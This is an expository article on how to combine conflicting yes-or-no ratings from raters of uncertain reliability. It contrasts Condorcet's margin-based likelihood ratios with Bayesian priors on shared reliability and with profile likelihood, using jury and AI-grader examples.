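# Combining Conflicting Ratings: Priors on Rater Reliability versus Likelihood-Based Methods

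## What it takes to combine raters who disagree

In statistics and decision theory, combining conflicting ratings means inferring the truth from several sources that judge the same thing differently. Doctors face this problem with diagnostic tests, courts with witnesses, and AI developers with the people and language models that grade AI output. The mathematics goes back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet asked how often a majority of jurors reaches the right verdict. How much each judgement should count depends on how reliable its source is, and often nobody knows that exactly.

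Five graders read an AI system's reply to a factual question. Three pass it and two fail it. Given those votes, how probable is it that the reply deserves a pass?

Each grader here is a *rater*, a word that covers any source of judgements: a person, a laboratory test, a language model used as a judge. The reply is the *item*. A rater's *reliability*, *p*, is the probability that the rater's yes-or-no rating is correct. (One number per rater is enough only if the rater passes bad replies as often as he or she fails good ones, so assume that for now.)

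Suppose all five graders have *p* = 0.7. If the reply deserves a pass, three graders were right and two were wrong, and this exact pattern of votes had probability 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.0309. If it deserves a fail, three were wrong and two were right, and the probability was 0.3³ × 0.7² = 0.0132. Each is a *likelihood*, the probability of the observed ratings if a hypothesis is true. Dividing the first by the second gives the *likelihood ratio*, 7/3, which means the votes are about 2.33 times as probable if the reply deserves a pass as if it deserves a fail.

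To get from this likelihood ratio to the probability that the reply is good, we also need the *prior odds*, the odds that the reply deserves a pass before anyone looks at the votes. By Bayes's theorem, the *posterior odds*, the odds after the votes, equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. If half of the system's replies deserve a pass, the prior odds are 1:1, the posterior odds are 7:3, and the probability is 70%. If only a quarter do, the prior odds are 1:3, the posterior odds are 7:9, and the probability is 44%. Failing the reply is then more likely to be correct, even though most of the graders passed it.

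With even prior odds, three passes and two fails give the same 70% as a single pass from one grader, because two of the passes cancel the two fails. The result depends on the *margin*, the number of raters in the majority minus the number in the minority. A 4–1 split has a margin of three and gives 93%, and a unanimous panel gives 99%. Averaged over all possible splits, a majority of five such graders is right 84% of the time, but that figure applies only before the split is known.

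Multiplying the five probabilities together also assumed *conditional independence*, which means that, given the correct answer and the raters' reliabilities, one rater's error doesn't change the probability of another's. The assumption allows good graders to agree often, since they are all responding to the same reply, but it rules out errors with a common cause. *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that secret ballots do not guarantee conditional independence, because raters who never talk may still have seen the same misleading evidence. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) says the assumption is often implausible for language models used as judges, since they share training text, architectures and prompt templates.

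### Adding up log-odds

Now let the graders differ, so that rater *i* has reliability $p_i$. A pass from rater *i* has probability $p_i$ if the reply is good and $1-p_i$ if it is bad, so it multiplies the odds by $p_i/(1-p_i)$. A fail multiplies them by the inverse. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Write $x_i = +1$ for a pass and $-1$ for a fail, and let π be the prior probability that the reply deserves a pass:

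$$\ln(\text{posterior odds}) = \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The reply passes if the total is above zero, which means the weighted votes must sum to more than $\ln((1-\pi)/\pi)$. In the example, they sum to 0.85. If half of all replies are good, the threshold is zero and the reply passes. If only a quarter are good, the threshold rises to 1.10 and the reply fails.

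If the reliabilities are right and the errors are independent, no other way of using the votes makes fewer mistakes on average. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, give a short argument for even prior odds. For any pattern of votes, either the raters who said yes were right and the others wrong, or the reverse. The rule always picks the more probable of the two, so a rule that sometimes picks the other can at best do equally well.

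Social scientists usually credit the rule to *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and to an unpublished 1979 proof by Lloyd Shapley, which contributed to *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984). But *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth* (Grofman, Owen and Feld, 1983) traces the same theorem to earlier work in engineering, including a 1961 dissertation on building reliable digital systems from redundant parts.

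A rater's weight is zero at *p* = 0.5, 0.41 at 0.6, 0.85 at 0.7, 2.20 at 0.9 and 4.60 at 0.99, so it grows slowly at first and then steeply. Below 0.5 the weight is negative, and the rule counts the rater's vote for the opposite answer. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, points out that a judge who is right 30% of the time is exactly as useful as one who is right 70% of the time, provided one knows which is which. A rater's weight does not depend on who else is on the panel. Grofman and colleagues call this counterintuitive, but it follows from Bayes's theorem, in which the order of the evidence does not affect the result.

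Weighted voting reduces to majority voting when all the weights are equal and positive and the prior odds are even. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe majority voting as the natural first instinct for combining the answers of several language models, and prove that it is optimal when the models are equally accurate. They extend this result to repeated samples from one model, but it still requires the samples to err independently, which is a strong assumption when the same model answers the same question each time.

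Their version of the rule also covers questions with more than two options. With *K* options, the weight is $\ln((K-1)p/(1-p))$ if wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options. They shuffle the labels to meet this condition. A rater who is right half the time has a weight of 0 on a yes-or-no question and 1.10 on a question with four options.

When reliabilities differ, a minority can win. Shapley and Grofman take three people with reliabilities 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, whose weights are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. (The paper prints smaller weights because it uses base-10 logarithms, though it labels them base *e*. Changing the base scales all the weights equally, so it doesn't affect any decision.) The two less reliable people have a combined weight of 0.61, which is less than the third person's 0.85, so the best policy is to let the third person decide alone. That policy is right 70% of the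 time, compared with 67.3% for majority voting.

If the weakest person's accuracy rises from 0.55 to 0.65, their weight becomes 0.62. The two weaker people then have a combined weight of 1.02, enough to outvote the strongest, whose weight is unchanged. Majority voting becomes optimal, with an accuracy of 71.9%.

Their five-person example, in which two people have reliability 0.9 and three have 0.6, fits the graders well. Following one of the strong graders is right 90.0% of the time, majority voting 87.7%, and log-odds weighting 92.7%. The weighted rule follows the two strong graders when they agree and the majority of the other three when they don't. If the three weak graders pass the reply and the two strong ones fail it, the vote is 3–2 for a pass, but at even prior odds the probability that the reply deserves to pass is only 4%.

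Rough weights often lead to the same decision as exact ones. On this panel, weights of 1/3, 1/3, 1/9, 1/9 and 1/9 produce the same verdicts as the exact logarithms, because the same groups of raters outvote the others. The probabilities differ, however, so anyone who needs to know how confident to be in a verdict needs accurate weights.

### Why averaging gives a different answer

Many people combine ratings by averaging them. With pass and fail votes, this means treating the share of passes as a probability. Three passes out of five and thirty out of fifty both give 60%, so averaging ignores the additional evidence from the larger panel. With a rater reliability of *p* = 0.7 and even prior odds, the log-odds rule gives 70% for the first panel, where passes lead by one vote, and 99.98% for the second, where they lead by ten. Few people would trust the second figure, and they have some reason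 not to, since it requires the reliability to be exactly 0.7 and the fifty raters' errors to be independent.

The gap is easiest to see when the ratings are probabilities. In *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, Piccione and Rubinstein (2026) ask how likely a newborn is to have a genetic trait after testing positive on two conditionally independent tests, A and B. One per cent of all newborns have the trait, compared with 70% of those who test positive on A and 20% of those who test positive on B.

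The answer is 98.3%. Test A moves the odds from 1:99 to 7:3, which is a likelihood ratio of 231. Test B moves them from 1:99 to 1:4, a likelihood ratio of 24.75. Multiply both into the prior odds and the result is 57.75 to 1. The 20% looks like evidence against the trait when it stands next to 70%, but a test that lifts the probability from 1% to 20% is strong evidence for it. The two results do not conflict at all. In general, if *s* is the base rate and $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are the two predictive values, the posterior odds are

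$$\frac{1-s}{s}\cdot\frac{\phi_1}{1-\phi_1}\cdot\frac{\phi_2}{1-\phi_2}$$

The first factor is there because each predictive value already contains the base rate, and multiplying the two counts it twice.

Piccione and Rubinstein gave a version of this problem to students at New York University and the University of East Anglia. The survey described the base rate as "a very small proportion" instead of 1%, so they counted any answer of 91% or more as correct. Of the 93 participants, 3% answered correctly, 20% averaged the two numbers to get 45%, 14% multiplied them to get 14%, and 14% took the larger. Only a fifth went above 70%, which is the least that two positive results should imply. In a separate group given predictive values of 80% and 60%, 27% averaged them and 1% answered correctly.

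The students earned nothing extra for accuracy, and the two economists do not claim to estimate how common each habit is in the population. They also cite earlier experiments by Budescu and Yu in which people came closer to the Bayesian answer when the signals were extreme and consistent. So the survey shows that averaging is a common reflex on a problem like this one, but it provides little evidence about how professional graders behave. Averaging is also easier to justify when two raters have looked at the same evidence, because the second opinion then adds little, but the survey question explicitly excluded that case.

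Averaging is also a mistake when graders report probabilities. If half of all replies are good, and two well-calibrated graders with independent errors each give a particular reply a 70% chance of being good, the combined probability is 84%, while the average is only 70%.

### The prior on the answer and the prior on reliability

So far, "prior" has meant the probability, before the votes come in, that the reply deserves a pass. This prior on the answer sets the threshold. Shapley and Grofman note that if one alternative is more likely from the start, the group should require more than a simple majority to choose the other, without changing any individual's weight.

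A *prior on reliability* is a probability distribution over *p*, set before seeing the ratings, that affects how much the votes count. The usual choice is a Beta(*a*, *b*) distribution, which acts like *a* earlier successes and *b* earlier failures and has mean *a*/(*a*+*b*). This prior is separate from the prior on the answer, since one can be sure that half of all replies are good without knowing how good the graders are, or the reverse. Li gives each judge on a panel of language models its own Beta distribution over accuracy, but the formula that combines their verdicts has no term for the prior on the answer, which amounts to assuming even prior odds.

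When the raters' reliabilities are known, the only remaining disagreement is about the prior on the answer. A Bayesian multiplies the likelihood ratio of 7/3 by the prior odds and reports a probability. A likelihoodist, who holds that the likelihood ratio by itself measures how strongly data favour one hypothesis over another, reports only the ratio. Both give the votes the same weights, as do frequentists, who judge a procedure by how often it errs in repeated use. Berend and Kontorovich derive these weights from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a theorem that identifies the best test between two hypotheses without using a prior.

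This agreement ends once *p* is unknown, because "the reply deserves a pass" no longer fixes the probability of a 3–2 vote. If the graders share a reliability of 0.55, a 3–2 vote for a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. At 0.9 the ratio is 9, and at 0.4 it falls below one, so the vote is evidence that the reply should fail. A likelihood-based method has to assume a value for *p* or estimate it from data, while a Bayesian method averages over the possible values. Berend and Kontorovich show that when reliabilities are unknown, no decision rule is best for every value they might take, but a Beta prior on each reliability determines a best rule, with weights that combine the prior and the rater's track record.

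For a single item and a separate, independent prior on each rater, averaging over the priors just replaces the known reliability with the mean of *p*. A rater then passes a good reply with probability equal to that mean, and a bad reply with probability one minus the mean. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(70, 30) both have mean 0.7, so both give the 3–2 vote a ratio of 7/3, although the second reflects far more confidence about the raters' reliability. The spread of the prior matters when the whole panel shares one unknown reliability. Each vote is then evidence about the accuracy of the others, and the prior can reverse the order in which a likelihood ratio ranks two sets of votes.

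## How a prior on shared reliability reverses a ranking by likelihood ratio

Take a panel whose raters all have the same reliability *p*, and suppose for now that everyone knows *p*. If $n_1$ raters pass a reply and $n_0$ fail it, these votes have probability $p^{n_1}(1-p)^{n_0}$ if the reply deserves a pass and $(1-p)^{n_1}p^{n_0}$ if it deserves a fail. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{p^{n_1}(1-p)^{n_0}}{(1-p)^{n_1}p^{n_0}}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{n_1-n_0}$$

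This is Condorcet's formula. The exponent is the margin, and the size of the panel has dropped out.

The formula ranks some votes in an order that few people would choose. *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin* (List, 2004) compares a unanimous vote to convict by a jury of 12 with a 507–493 vote to convict by a jury of 1,000. The margins are 12 and 14, so the divided vote is stronger evidence of guilt at any reliability above one half. If *p* is 0.6, the likelihood ratio is 130 for the unanimous vote and 292 for the divided one. *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence* (Atkinson and Romeijn, 2009) makes the same point with votes of 10–0 and 56–44, for which the ratios are 58 and 130.

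List accepts this ranking, given the assumptions behind it, and concludes that a rule meant to convict only when guilt is probable enough should require a fixed margin of votes. Juries and parliaments usually define a special majority as a proportion instead, such as two thirds. Suppose that jurors have a reliability of 0.6, that the probability of guilt before the vote is one in a thousand, and that the court wants 99% certainty. The required margin is then 29 votes, so a jury of 29 has to be unanimous, but a jury of 600 may convict by 315 votes to 285.

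### Making the reliability unknown but shared

A conviction by 315 votes to 285 looks unsafe. Atkinson and Romeijn, two philosophers at the University of Groningen, trace the problem to the assumption that *p* is known. Votes are evidence about the raters as well as about the item. The question was probably easy for the raters if ten out of ten agree, and probably hard if a hundred split 56–44.

They first check whether one value of *p* could plausibly explain both votes by finding which values put the observed margin within two standard deviations of the expected margin. They report that *p* must be at least 0.786 for the 10–0 panel and at most 0.606 for the 56–44 panel. Their algebra omits a factor of two in front of a square root, and their equation, solved correctly, gives 0.714 and 0.655 instead. The two ranges still don't overlap, so they are right that if the panels share a reliability,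 at least one of them has voted in an improbable way.

Their model keeps the votes independent given *p* but replaces the known *p* with a uniform prior from 1/2 to 1. The raters are no worse than a coin, and every reliability above that is equally likely. (Strictly, they use two reliabilities, one for guilty defendants and one for innocent ones, with the same prior on each. Any given defendant is one or the other, so only one of the two ever matters.)

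A substitution makes the model easy to solve. Let *r* be the probability that a rater passes the reply. For a good reply *r* equals *p* and lies above one half, and for a bad reply it equals 1 − *p* and lies below. With even prior odds, *r* is uniform between 0 and 1, and asking whether the reply is good amounts to asking whether *r* is above one half. After *n* votes, *r* has a Beta($n_1+1$, $n_0+1$) distribution, and the probability that the reply deserves a fail is the part of that distribution below one half:

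$$P(\text{deserves a fail}\mid\text{votes})=\frac{(n+1)!}{n_1!\,n_0!}\int_0^{1/2} r^{n_1}(1-r)^{n_0}\,dr$$

This is also the chance of getting at most $n_0$ heads in *n* + 1 tosses of a fair coin, so small cases can be worked out by hand. For a 10–0 vote it is the chance of no heads in eleven tosses, 1/2048, so the majority is right with probability 0.9995. For 56–44 the majority is right with probability 0.8839, which reverses the order of the two votes.

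The five graders who split 3–2 over a reply are a smaller example. At a known reliability of 0.7, their vote and a single pass both gave a probability of 70%. Under the uniform prior, the single pass gives 75% and the 3–2 vote gives 66%. List's 507–493 jury gives 67%, only slightly more than the five graders, so under this prior its vote is weaker evidence than one juror's.

Laplace solved the same model in 1816, in *Sur l'application du calcul des probabilités à la philosophie naturelle*, though Atkinson and Romeijn's 2009 paper does not cite him. He was arguing against a rule that let the English House of Lords convict by a majority of twelve votes, however many peers were judging. Defenders of the rule could reason that opposed votes cancel and leave the equivalent of a unanimous jury of twelve. Laplace calculated that a conviction by 112 votes to 100 is wrong about one time in five, and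 a unanimous conviction by twelve jurors one time in 8,192. His closed formula for the error is the coin-tossing sum above.

A fixed proportion does not hold the error steady either. If two thirds of the judges must agree, Laplace's error is nearly 1/4 with six judges and below 1/7 with twelve. Atkinson and Romeijn prove that if the margin stays fixed while the panel grows, the probability that the majority is right falls steadily towards one half. They also prove that this probability rises to one whenever the margin grows faster than the square root of the panel size, as it does when the majority's share of the votes stays fixed.

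Laplace's approximation also gives a rule of thumb for close votes in large panels. The margin divided by the square root of the number of raters is a number of standard deviations, and the normal tail beyond it is about the chance that the majority is wrong. For a 56–44 vote, this is 12/10, or 1.2 standard deviations, which leaves an 11.5% chance of error. A panel four times as large needs twice the margin for the same confidence. *Learning juror competence* (2011), the published version of Romeijn and Atkinson's work, keeps the uniform prior and the dependence on jury size.

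The difference can be large enough to change a verdict. If one defendant in a thousand is guilty and reliability is known to be 0.6, a vote of 315 to 285 for guilt makes the probability of guilt 99.5%. With the uniform prior on a shared reliability, the same vote makes it 0.8%.

Atkinson and Romeijn say that the model updates on the votes only once. The votes change the distribution of *r*, and both the probability that the reply is good and the expected reliability of the raters can then be calculated from that distribution without using the votes again. This is their answer to the possible objection that the model uses the votes twice, first to work out how good the raters are and then to judge the reply.

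### The same result with a Beta prior

A uniform prior from 1/2 to 1 has no setting for how much anyone knows about the raters. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior does, and it leads to a simpler formula. Suppose that the whole panel shares one reliability *p*, drawn from Beta(*a*, *b*), and that the prior on *p* is the same whether the reply is good or bad. Averaging the probability of the votes over this prior gives the *integrated likelihood* of each hypothesis. The ratio of the two is

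$$\frac{\int_0^1 p^{\,n_1}(1-p)^{n_0}\;p^{\,a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^{n_1}p^{\,n_0}\;p^{\,a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}\,dp}=\frac{\Gamma(a+n_1)\,\Gamma(b+n_0)}{\Gamma(a+n_0)\,\Gamma(b+n_1)}$$

Each integral is a beta function, and their common denominator $\Gamma(a+b+n)$ cancels. Since $\Gamma(x+1)=x\,\Gamma(x)$, most of what remains cancels too. If $n_1$ is larger than $n_0$, the result is a product with one factor for each unit of margin:

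$$\prod_{i=n_0}^{n_1-1}\frac{a+i}{b+i}=\frac{a+n_0}{b+n_0}\times\frac{a+n_0+1}{b+n_0+1}\times\cdots\times\frac{a+n_1-1}{b+n_1-1}$$

Under Condorcet's formula, each unit of margin multiplies the odds by the same factor, *p*/(1 − *p*). With a prior on shared reliability, the product starts at the number of raters in the minority, so the size of each factor depends on that number.

If we pair one pass with one fail, exactly one of the two raters was right, whatever the correct answer is. The pair therefore gives no evidence about the reply, as in Condorcet's formula, but it adds one success and one failure to the panel's record. With a Beta(7, 3) prior on the five graders' shared reliability, the two such pairs in their 3–2 vote change the prior to Beta(9, 5) and lower its mean from 0.70 to 0.64. The remaining pass then has a likelihood ratio of 9/5 instead of 7/3, and the probability that the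 reply is good is 64%. With the firmer Beta(70, 30) prior, the ratio is 72/32 and the probability is 69%, because four votes barely change a prior equivalent to a hundred votes.

It also follows that conflict always weakens a majority if *a* is larger than *b*. Adding one pass and one fail to a vote removes the factor $(a+n_0)/(b+n_0)$ from the product and puts $(a+n_1)/(b+n_1)$ in its place. The new factor is closer to one, so the whole ratio falls. With a fixed margin and an ever larger panel, every factor tends to one, and so does their product. (If *a* equals *b*, every factor is exactly one from the start. Someone who thinks the raters are as likely to be wrong as right learns nothing about the reply from any vote.)

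Beta(2, 1) is the easiest case. Its factors are $(i+2)/(i+1)$, each numerator cancels the next denominator, and the ratio reduces to

$$\frac{n_1+1}{n_0+1}$$

A 10–0 vote then has a ratio of 11, and a 56–44 vote has a ratio of 57/45, or about 1.27. At even prior odds, the probability that the majority is right is 92% for the first vote and 56% for the second.

Under this Beta(2, 1) prior, the probability that the reply is good is $(n_1+1)/(n+2)$, which is close to the share of raters who passed it. Three passes out of five give 57%, and thirty out of fifty give 60%. Treating the share of passes as a probability is therefore almost correct when knowledge of the panel is this vague, although it is a mistake when reliability is known.

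This is much lower than Laplace's answer because Beta(2, 1) puts a quarter of its weight below 0.5, which allows raters to be worse than chance. Laplace ruled this out. He would have given a thirty-to-twenty majority a probability above 90% of being right, and a larger panel with the same proportion a higher one still. Both priors rank 10–0 above 56–44, but they give very different probabilities that each majority is right.

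### How firm the prior must be to restore the margin ranking

A Bayesian who is sure enough of *p* agrees with Condorcet's formula. The sum *a* + *b* measures how sure, since it acts as the number of earlier ratings behind the prior. Keeping the prior mean at 0.6 and raising this number gives the following likelihood ratios:

| *a* + *b* | Standard deviation of the prior | Ratio for 10–0 | Ratio for 56–44 |
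|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.148 | 10.5 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 41.4 | 11.3 |
| 450 | 0.023 | 53.2 | 53.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 55.6 | 82.8 |
| *p* known to be 0.6 | 0 | 57.7 | 129.7 |

The divided panel of a hundred provides stronger evidence than the unanimous panel of ten only when the prior's strength exceeds about 452 ratings. At that strength, the prior is equivalent to about 271 correct and 181 incorrect ratings, and it places *p* between roughly 0.555 and 0.645 with 95% probability. With a prior mean of 0.7, the threshold is about 490.

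Most of the change in the table is in the last column. As the prior weakens from certainty to the equivalent of a hundred earlier ratings, the ratio for 10–0 falls by less than a third, while the ratio for 56–44 falls by more than nine tenths. The ranking reverses mainly because a close vote in a large panel becomes much weaker evidence.

The prior must be far firmer for List's two juries, because the larger jury is so evenly divided. At a prior mean of 0.6, a vote of 507–493 ranks above 12–0 only when *a* + *b* reaches about 6,070, which means knowing *p* to within just over one percentage point.

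Even a long record of earlier ratings with known answers makes the prior firm only if the items are about equally hard, or if someone can tell beforehand how hard each one is. This is because the prior has to describe how reliable the raters are on *this* item. Laplace wrote that a judge's probability of being right is different in each case, and Atkinson and Romeijn also treat reliability as specific to the question. If a panel is right 60% of the time overall because it is right 80% of the time on easy items and 40% on hard ones, even a million earlier ratings leave its reliability on the next item uncertain if no one can tell which kind it is.

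### When no reversal occurs

Now change one assumption. Each rater still has an unknown reliability with a Beta(*a*, *b*) prior, but every rater's reliability is drawn separately, and each rater votes once. Since no vote is then evidence about another rater, the prior mean *a*/(*a* + *b*) takes the place of *p* in Condorcet's formula, and the likelihood ratio is

$$\left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{n_1-n_0}$$

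When each rater's reliability is drawn separately from a Beta(2, 1) prior, the ratio is 1,024 for a 10–0 vote and 4,096 for a 56–44 vote. When all raters share a single reliability drawn from that prior, the ratios are 11 and 1.27. Uncertainty about reliability can therefore reverse the ranking only if it is about something the raters have in common.

A shared *p* makes the votes correlated, even though they are independent given both *p* and the correct answer. Under a shared Beta(6, 4) prior, a rater is right with probability 0.60, which rises to 0.64 once another rater turns out to be right. Such votes are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. *Condorcet's jury theorem in light of de Finetti's theorem* (Ladha, 1993) proves a jury theorem for exchangeable votes.

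Real panels usually fall between the two extremes, with raters who differ but come from the same pool or face the same difficult question. Atkinson and Romeijn leave this case open and expect that it may need numerical simulation. But it can be solved directly when each rater votes only once. Suppose the raters' reliabilities vary independently around an unknown panel average *μ*. Given *μ*, each rater is right with probability *μ*, however widely the reliabilities vary. The votes then have the same probabilities as if every rater had reliability *μ*, so the product formula holds with the Beta prior placed on *μ*. The ranking can therefore reverse even when the raters are not equally reliable, as long as their average reliability is unknown, at least on this item.

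This also shows why the argument can assume a shared reliability even though graders differ. On a single item, their differences don't matter until there is some way to tell the better graders from the worse.

### When the margin ranking is right, and other routes to panel size

Sometimes *p* is known, as it might be for repeated runs of a well-studied laboratory test, if their errors are independent. Condorcet's formula is then correct, and the prior on reliability adds nothing. Atkinson and Romeijn concede this, and say that anyone who sees such incompatible votes from panels of the same known reliability must conclude that a freak accident has occurred.

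A likelihood ratio can strongly favor one verdict even when the vote is very unlikely under both. With 1,000 jurors of reliability 0.6, the expected number of correct votes is 600 and the standard deviation is 15.5. Suppose the jurors vote 507–493 to convict. If the defendant is guilty, 507 jurors were right, which is six standard deviations too few. If the defendant is innocent, only 493 were right, which is almost seven too few. The likelihood ratio of 292 therefore compares two events that should practically never happen. The ratio is calculated correctly, but almost anyone who saw this vote would sooner doubt the 0.6. Fixing *p* rules out that doubt, which a prior with even a little spread would allow.

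Panel size can also matter when every reliability is known. List shows that Condorcet's formula needs raters to be equally good at recognising good and bad items. Suppose they pass a good reply with probability $p_1$ and fail a bad one with probability $p_0$. An unopposed pass then multiplies the odds by $p_1/(1-p_0)$. A pass and a fail together no longer cancel, and each such pair multiplies the odds by

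$$\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{p_0(1-p_0)}$$

Lenient graders might pass 70% of good replies and 40% of bad ones. Each pair of opposing votes then multiplies the odds that a reply is good by 0.875, so the likelihood ratio is 269 for a 10–0 vote and only 2.3 for a 56–44 vote. The ranking has reversed without any prior on reliability. A 52–48 majority for a pass would be evidence that the reply should fail, at odds of about 65 to 1, because 52 passes out of 100 is closer to the 40 expected for a bad reply than to the 70 expected for a good one.

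With strict graders, the effect is reversed. If they pass 60% of good replies and 30% of bad ones, each pair of one pass and one fail raises the odds that the reply is good, and the likelihood ratio is about 1,000 for 10–0 and 1.5 million for 56–44. Atkinson and Romeijn set List's explanation aside because it does not capture the idea that a close vote is a sign of a hard question. Known but unequal error rates make panel size matter for an unrelated reason, and they make the unanimous panel stronger evidence only when the raters are lenient. When combining real ratings, though, leniency matters at least as much as the prior, because lenient graders are common and a single number for reliability cannot describe them.

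Another possibility is that people judge less carefully in a large group. List (2003), in *What is special about the proportion?*, works out how fast reliability would have to fall for the proportion alone to determine the strength of the evidence. The weight of a vote, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), must equal *k*/*n*, where *n* is the size of the panel and *k* is a constant. The total weight is then *k* times the margin divided by *n*, which depends only on the proportion. If *k* is 10, raters have a reliability of 0.73 on a panel of ten and 0.52 on a panel of a hundred, and a 10–0 vote again far outranks a 56–44 vote. List doubts that anyone's reliability follows this exact curve. If it did, large juries would not approach certainty as Condorcet's theorem predicts, because reliability would fall too fast for the extra votes to make up for it.

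Atkinson and Romeijn acknowledge that unanimity in a small group can come from groupthink instead of skill. They suggest a prior with more weight near *r* = 1/2, which lowers confidence in all votes, including unanimous ones.

The oldest objection is to the prior itself. Siméon Denis Poisson returned to Laplace's problem in 1835, and in *Recherches sur la probabilité des jugements, principalement en matière criminelle* he pointed out that infinitely many priors favour truth over error and that nothing singles out the uniform one. He also found it unacceptable that Laplace's probability of error for a 7–5 verdict, about 2/7, would be the same whatever class of people the jurors came from. Laplace had also assumed even odds of guilt, although a defendant reaches trial only after others have found reason to suspect him.

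Poisson instead estimated both quantities from French court records. For the years before 1831, he found a juror reliability of slightly under 3/4 and a probability of guilt before trial of 0.64. Condorcet's formula with a margin of two then multiplies prior odds of 16:9 by 3², giving odds of 16:1 and an error of 0.06, as Poisson reports. Part of the gap between Laplace's 0.29 and Poisson's 0.06 comes from the prior odds of guilt rather than the prior on reliability. If Laplace's model starts from Poisson's 0.64, its error for a 7–5 verdict falls to 0.19, which is still three times Poisson's.

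The dispute also reached people who weren't mathematicians. *By what majority?* (Hacking, 2014) quotes a speaker in Paris on 14 August 1835 who drew laughter from the left when he put the chance that a 7–5 verdict was wrong at about one in four.

Poisson is right that the uniform prior is arbitrary and that data about jurors should replace it where they exist. But his own calculation uses one reliability for every case, while Laplace's prior lets reliability vary. In the records, juries convicted 61% of defendants, and 7% of all defendants were convicted by a 7–5 vote. Poisson estimated two unknowns from these two figures, so their match with the records can't show whether some cases are harder than others. If some are, 7–5 verdicts come disproportionately from the hard ones, where jurors are less reliable than 3/4, and the error rate among 7–5 verdicts is higher than 0.06. Poisson himself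 thought that calculating the chance of error in a single known case required a precarious hypothesis. Laplace's prior was such a hypothesis, and Poisson's single value for reliability avoids it only by treating every case as equally hard.

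## Maximising over unknown reliability versus averaging over it

Poisson objected to Laplace's prior, so the prior may be the reason a 10–0 vote ranks above a 56–44 vote. We can test this by dropping the prior but keeping reliability unknown.

Reliability is a *nuisance parameter* here, meaning that the calculation needs it although the question is about the reply. Statisticians have two common ways of removing such a parameter. One is *profile likelihood*, which gives each hypothesis whichever value of *p* fits the votes best. The other is the integrated likelihood already used with Beta priors. For $n_1$ passes, $n_0$ fails and a prior density *g*(*p*), the two ratios are

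$$\frac{\max_p\,p^{n_1}(1-p)^{n_0}}{\max_p\,(1-p)^{n_1}p^{n_0}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\int p^{n_1}(1-p)^{n_0}\,g(p)\,dp}{\int (1-p)^{n_1}p^{n_0}\,g(p)\,dp}$$

Suppose that *p* lies between 1/2 and 1 and that most raters pass the reply. If the reply is good, the best-fitting *p* is the share of passes, $f=n_1/n$. If it is bad, most of the raters were wrong, so the best-fitting *p* is the lowest one allowed, 1/2. Any pattern of *n* votes then has probability $1/2^n$, and the profile ratio is

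$$2^n f^{\,n_1}(1-f)^{n_0}$$

This gives 1,024 for the 10–0 vote and 2.06 for the 56–44 vote, so the unanimous panel has a much higher ratio even without a prior density. Laplace's uniform prior gave the same order, with ratios of 2,047 and 7.6. Condorcet's formula reverses this order only because it uses the same fixed value of *p* for both hypotheses.

The expected reliabilities in Atkinson and Romeijn's model show the same pattern, but less strongly. After a 10–0 vote, their formulas give the raters an expected reliability of 0.92 if the reply is good and 0.54 if it is bad, whereas profile likelihood uses 1 and 0.5.

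As with averaging, the reversal depends on the raters sharing one reliability. If profile likelihood instead fits a separate reliability to each rater, the best fit assuming the reply is good makes everyone who passed it always right and everyone who failed it right half the time. Assuming the reply is bad swaps these values. The likelihood ratio is then two to the power of the margin, or 1,024 for 10–0 and 4,096 for 56–44, so the divided panel again has the higher ratio.

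With a shared reliability, the averaged ratios are larger than the profile ratios, even though averaging is supposed to be the more cautious method. If the reply is bad, all ten raters in the 10–0 vote were wrong, which has a probability of only 1 in 1,024 even at *p* = 1/2. Averaging includes higher values of *p*, where ten errors are much less likely. Overall, averaging divides the likelihood that the reply is bad by 11, and the likelihood that it is good by only 5.5.

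For close votes in large panels, the profile likelihood ratio is about $e^{z^2/2}$, where *z* is the margin divided by the square root of the number of raters. This is the counterpart of Laplace's rule of thumb. The two methods can disagree about whether a small panel or a large one gives stronger evidence. A single pass has a profile ratio of 2 and an averaged ratio of 3, while a 55–45 vote has ratios of 1.65 and 5.3. The single pass is therefore stronger evidence under profile likelihood, but the 55–45 vote is stronger under the uniform prior.

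### The assumption that raters beat chance

Now let the raters' reliability *p* be anything from 0 to 1. If the reply is good and *p* is 0.56, each rater passes it with probability 0.56. If the reply is bad and *p* is 0.44, each rater also passes it with probability 0.56, so we cannot distinguish the two cases from the votes.

Every explanation on which the reply is good therefore has a twin on which it is bad, and the twin fits equally well. The profile ratio is 1 for every vote, even 10–0, because ten raters who agree may all be right or all be wrong. The integrated ratio is also 1 if the prior is symmetric around one half, as a uniform prior from 0 to 1 is. More raters don't help, because their votes only measure the pass rate more precisely. (The same symmetry allows models that estimate reliability from unlabelled data to swap their labels.)

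The votes can't break this tie, so both methods rely on the assumption that raters tend to beat chance. A user of profile likelihood excludes every value of *p* below one half. A Bayesian can do the same, as Atkinson and Romeijn did, or can just make those values less probable. Without this assumption, a flat density would make every verdict worthless as evidence.

### Three raters against forty-five

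How firmly someone excludes worse-than-chance panels can also decide a ranking. Compare a 3–0 vote with a 30–15 vote.

With *p* at least 1/2, the profile ratio is 8 for the 3–0 vote. It is 12.8 for the 30–15 vote, which contains fifteen groups of two passes and one fail, each multiplying the ratio by 32/27. Averaging over a uniform prior from 1/2 to 1 also gives the larger panel the higher ratio, 76 compared with 15.

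A Beta(2, 1) prior reverses this order. The product formula for Beta priors gives a ratio of 4 for 3–0 and 31/16, or about 1.9, for 30–15. Both methods treat reliability as unknown and shared, so this time the difference comes from the prior.

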